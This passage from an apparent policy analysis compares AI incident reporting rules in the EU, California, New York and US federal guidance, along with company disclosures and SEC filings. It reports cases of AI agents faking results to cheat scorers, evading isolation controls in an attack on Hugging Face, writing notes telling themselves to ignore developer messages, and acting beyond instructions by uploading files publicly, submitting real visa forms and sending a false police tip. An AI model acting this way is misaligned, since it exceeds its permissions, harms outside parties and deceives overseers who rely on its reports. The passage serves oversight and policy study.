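| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Applies | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours |

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious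 harm. They also agree to update their safety report on a model if an incident or near miss undermines the report's conclusions, which is closer to a duty to revisit a release claim than anything in the other regimes covered here.

Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 72, providers must collect data on how a system performs throughout its life and check that it still complies with the Act. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act defines these by harm that has already happened, which excludes near misses. Both articles were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 should apply to almost nothing.

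California's law, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury, or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

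California law requires an incident report to include only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. That is enough to alert an official but far too little to check a claim made at release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and concludes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

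New York's final text adopts California's definition. An earlier version depended on death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, so the change adds some events that harm nobody. The shared definition would also let an analyst combine reports from the two states without reclassifying them.

### What the Hugging Face case showed

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack on Hugging Face, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

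California's answer is understandable. The attack injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe, so only the clause on deception could have applied. The agents had faked results and got around controls meant to isolate them, which fits the first half of that clause. The second half requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether fooling an automated scorer shows that, and the officials evidently thought it did not. But a law that leaves out an attack by about 700 agents on another company will collect very few reports, and hardly any about how models ordinarily behave.

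OpenAI may have notified the EU out of caution, so the notification doesn't prove that the European definition is better. The EU's reporting rules don't require an outside investigation, so the notification didn't guarantee one. METR examined the agents' conduct because OpenAI invited it to, on dates OpenAI chose. According to GovAI, the public learned of this year's incidents from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government testers, even though reporting laws were already in force.

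### Federal guidance and the White House process

In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test AI agents, and its case definition is the broadest of any official document discussed here. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

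The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. Many of the smaller oversteps that developers report in system cards could also qualify, depending on what "significant" means. NIST leaves severity scoring for future work, so two companies could set different thresholds and report very different numbers of incidents. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker directed, such as by hiding instructions on a web page. This exclusion helps analysts find causes, but they would need another source to check a claim about resistance to such attacks.

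*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes other parts of the guidance that would help an investigator, including tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and an analysis of root causes. The agencies also offer voluntary channels for reporting incidents and near misses to them.

In October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents and remedy the harm, and called this a national security obligation. But it specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

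In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety monitoring teams by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor with access to logs could supply event counts and exposure measurements, two of the things outsiders most lack. Whether auditors will do so depends on their contracts.

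Government staff could do the same work, but they would have to be independent of politicians as well as companies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office had asked officials at the federal AI testing centre to report to it informally. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, is one of the bodies behind the October guidance. If an administration wants good relations with a developer, both could dislike a finding that the developer's release claim was wrong.

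### What companies disclose voluntarily

OpenAI's framework from September 2026 sets the clearest deadlines of any company policy. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve other companies, take longer and have no fixed deadline. Employees who think OpenAI has wrongly withheld a case can appeal to senior leadership.

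The first six cases include behaviour that none of the laws above would clearly have covered. One model searched public code for exposed passwords to online services, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. Another wrote summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore developer messages, and OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. In a third case, agents were told to use only local files but uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could retrieve it.

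A reporting system needs near misses and minor failures like these, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. The oldest dated from October 2025, nearly a year before the public heard of it. The company also decides what counts as a reportable incident. It says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, which implies that its present ones depend partly on judgement.

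In October, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had acted on the real world. One was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

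The police case also shows a weakness in the EU, California and New York laws, which start the reporting deadline only when the developer learns of an incident. Had a 15-day deadline applied here, Anthropic could have met it and the police would still have waited more than two months. A developer that monitors its models badly may never learn of an incident, so the deadline may never start. Publishing the dates of each incident and its discovery would at least let readers see how long detection takes and correct recent incident counts for late reports.

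### How the systems compare

| Requirement | EU, largest models | EU, high-risk systems (postponed) | California | US federal guidance | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case definition | Yes | Yes | Yes, but very narrow | Partly: severity undefined | No fixed criteria |
| Near misses | Partly: as supporting evidence | No | Partly: some deception | Yes | Yes, in practice |
| Model version | Model, but perhaps not version | Not specified in Article 73 | No | Partly, through logs | Sometimes |
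| Exposure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Independent access | Regulators can demand it | Regulators can demand it | No | Recommended | By invitation |
| Publication | No | No | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Recommended | Yes |
| Duty to revisit release claims | Yes, for those who sign the code | Partly: continuing check on compliance | Not after an incident | No: only controls | No |

New York would score much as California does, since the two share a definition. The White House process has no published rules to judge.

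The empty row for exposure matters most. Even if every developer complied with every reporting system in the table, an outsider still couldn't check a claim of 3 failures per 100,000 conversations, because none of them would reveal how many conversations there were. Adding a usage figure to each report would take a developer almost no effort, though some developers would regard the figure as a commercial secret. They could give it to a regulator in confidence or publish it as a broad range. Even a range of 10 million to 30 million conversations would determine the rate to within a factor of three.

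The EU's code best meets the requirement to revise claims, but signatories send their revised safety reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. A user who relied on the original system card might never learn that the developer had revised its claims.

### Whether company filings fill the gap

Companies listed on US stock markets have an older duty to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings warn of the harms that AI later causes, and whether companies revise the filings after those harms occur.

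They collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted both incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (Cohen's kappa was 0.92). The researchers then took the 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed both before and after, and checked whether each filing mentioned that type of risk:

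| Risk type in the filings before the incident | Risk type in the filings after it | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Disclosed | 845 | 44.5% |
| Not disclosed | Disclosed | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed | Not disclosed | 7 | 0.4% |
| Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents therefore belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed. This share falls to 42% if the risks are grouped into seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a mention of any AI harm counts as a match.

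Companies' disclosures depend heavily on who is harmed. Filings had already covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether this gap could arise only because some companies disclose more types of risk than others. When they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, the rates of prior disclosure were 54% for system failures and 29% for harms to society, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Investors seldom lose money when a search engine cuts the traffic of independent news sites, so companies disclose little about it in their filings.

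The study also gives the only large-scale measure here of how often an incident changes what a company says. In 845 cases, the company warned of the risk both before and after the incident. It left the warning unchanged in 378 of these and edited it without adding anything about the risk in another 368. It added information about the type of risk in 66, referred to the product, technology or harm involved in 23, and reported the incident itself in 10. Across all 1,901 incidents, companies reported only 33, or 1.7%.

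Companies may leave the risk warnings in their filings unchanged after an incident because the warnings are vague, rather than because the companies are indifferent. A warning that AI "may produce errors" is as true after an incident as before it, so a company has little reason to rewrite it. Evidence can't contradict similarly vague claims in system cards either.

Disclosure has become more common. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies may just be adding general warnings to protect themselves. The researchers cite evidence that this happened with cybersecurity. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to warn of attacks regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became worse predictors of later breaches.

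The study leaves out several of the most important developers. It could not include OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, because OpenAI files nothing with the SEC. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, so a future version of the study may include it. Most of the incidents come from the news, which disproportionately covers large companies in English-speaking countries.

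### Proposals for reform

GovAI makes seven recommendations for state and EU law:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to tell which agent, and whose, took an action.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
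7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The first three items would have brought the Hugging Face attack within California's law and guaranteed an outside investigation. The fourth addresses the days when Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who. The list is much less useful for checking a rate, because none of the seven items calls for exposure data. It also calls for developers to fix the model, but not to correct what they claimed about it.

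Aviation history strongly supports reporting and sharing near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. AI developers are in a similar position when their models share a flaw, though a warning could reach every competitor within an hour.

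Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think that laws like New York's RAISE Act cover the wrong companies. The Act selects models by the computing power and money used to train them. Matias and Zhang would give more weight to how independently an agent works, where people use it and which tools it controls. A less capable model with access to a hospital's records could do more damage than a powerful one that only answers questions.

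They also want reports from everyone in the supply chain, because the developer of an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, never sees what most users do with it. In a demonstration they cite from the University of Toronto, freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. No developer's log would contain such an attack. Only the companies that deploy open-weight models, the people those models harm and whoever investigates afterwards can report these incidents.

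This proposal is sound but would make incidents harder to count. A deployer, a developer and a victim might each report the same event, so the system would need a shared case number from the start. Exposure would also be harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much people use a downloaded model. Claims made at the release of open-weight models may have to describe behaviour under stated test conditions, which anyone can repeat, instead of rates in actual use.

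Matias and Zhang also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and strict rules on conflicts of interest. They warn that training encourages models to mislead investigators, which is plausible because many of OpenAI's agents faked results to cheat the scoring.

### Objections and replies

#### Cost and trivial reports

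A law that required a separate report of every false completion could overwhelm regulators. Model M produced about 600 in a month, and most of them would only have annoyed someone. Staff would spend their time on paperwork and might overlook a serious failure.

Drug regulators avoid this by having companies sort reports before submitting them. In the United States, a company has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. It can put the others in periodic reports, which it normally submits every quarter for three years and then annually. AI law could likewise require individual reports for severe events and a monthly count of everything else. A count with the amount of use it covers is also more useful for checking a rate than 600 separate forms.

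The cost should be small for a large developer. If it costs two cents to have a language model screen a conversation, an audit of 200,000 conversations costs $4,000, plus the time to read whatever the model flags. Investigating serious incidents costs far more per case, but there are few of them.

Small companies have a better case for not measuring rare failures. A firm whose customer service bot holds 3,000 conversations a year can't show with 95% confidence that the bot's failure rate is below about 1 per 1,000, even if it checks every conversation and finds no failures (the rule of three). Asking it to measure rarer failures would be pointless, but it could pass complaints to the model's developer, who can combine them with those of other customers. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours a mixed system of this general kind, with mandatory reports,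 voluntary ones and a channel for the public.

#### Legal exposure

A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer observes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next failure. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from what they report.

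The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up an incident reporting programme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA also punished them for mistakes. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports in 1976. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so it encourages people to admit to near misses without excusing serious harm. The system has received about two million reports.

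That evidence supports a narrow safe harbour for AI. It could exempt prompt, honest reports of near misses from regulatory fines while leaving injured people free to sue. But it wouldn't establish how often incidents happen, so developers would still need audits to defend any rate they claim. NASA warns that its own reports have this limit, because nobody knows what share of events pilots report.

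American policy on this is unsettled. In September, Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) reported that the Treasury Secretary had refused to let the government act as a liability shield for AI companies. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, describes later advice from the White House task force that agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report. The two positions are compatible if the limit covers action by regulators but not lawsuits. But a temporary promise from agencies would do little to reassure a company deciding whether to write down something that a court might read in five years.

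#### Privacy

Investigators learn most from full transcripts, which can contain medical worries, business plans or the names of people who never used the model. Some business customers also require the developer to keep no logs.

Drug safety again suggests a workable compromise. Regulators hold detailed case reports, while the FDA's public files omit the written accounts. An AI regulator could likewise give investigators the transcript in confidence and publish only the date, model version, type of failure and severity. Readers would be less able to spot duplicates and judge whether a case was real, so an independent body would have to do both and publish how many reports it rejected. There is no good solution for customers whose conversations nobody keeps, but the developer can say that its claim excludes them or ask some of them to agree to a short audit.

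#### Penalising developers that look hardest

A developer that searches its logs carefully will find more failures than one that doesn't, and journalists will compare the totals. Suppose developer A checks 10 million tasks and reports 50 serious failures, while developer B checks 100,000 and reports 2. A found 0.5 failures per 100,000 tasks checked and B found 2, even though A's total is 25 times larger. The 95% interval for B's rate runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so B has checked too few tasks to show whether its rate is lower or much higher than A's.

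Real disclosures can be misread in the same way. Anthropic found most of its break-ins by searching its own transcripts. A company that never searched would have had nothing to announce, and might have seemed safer.

Publishing the number of tasks checked beside the number of failures would remove much of this unfairness, which is another reason to require exposure figures. A law could also set a minimum audit for every large developer, so that none benefits from failing to look for failures. It could treat failures that a company finds and reports itself more leniently than those a victim or journalist finds first. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the enforcement of reporting and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices, so a regulator could require the audits while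 withholding company names from the published counts. Anonymity would protect A from misleading headlines, but it would also stop customers from checking A's release claim against A's own record, so named figures with their denominators are better for that purpose.
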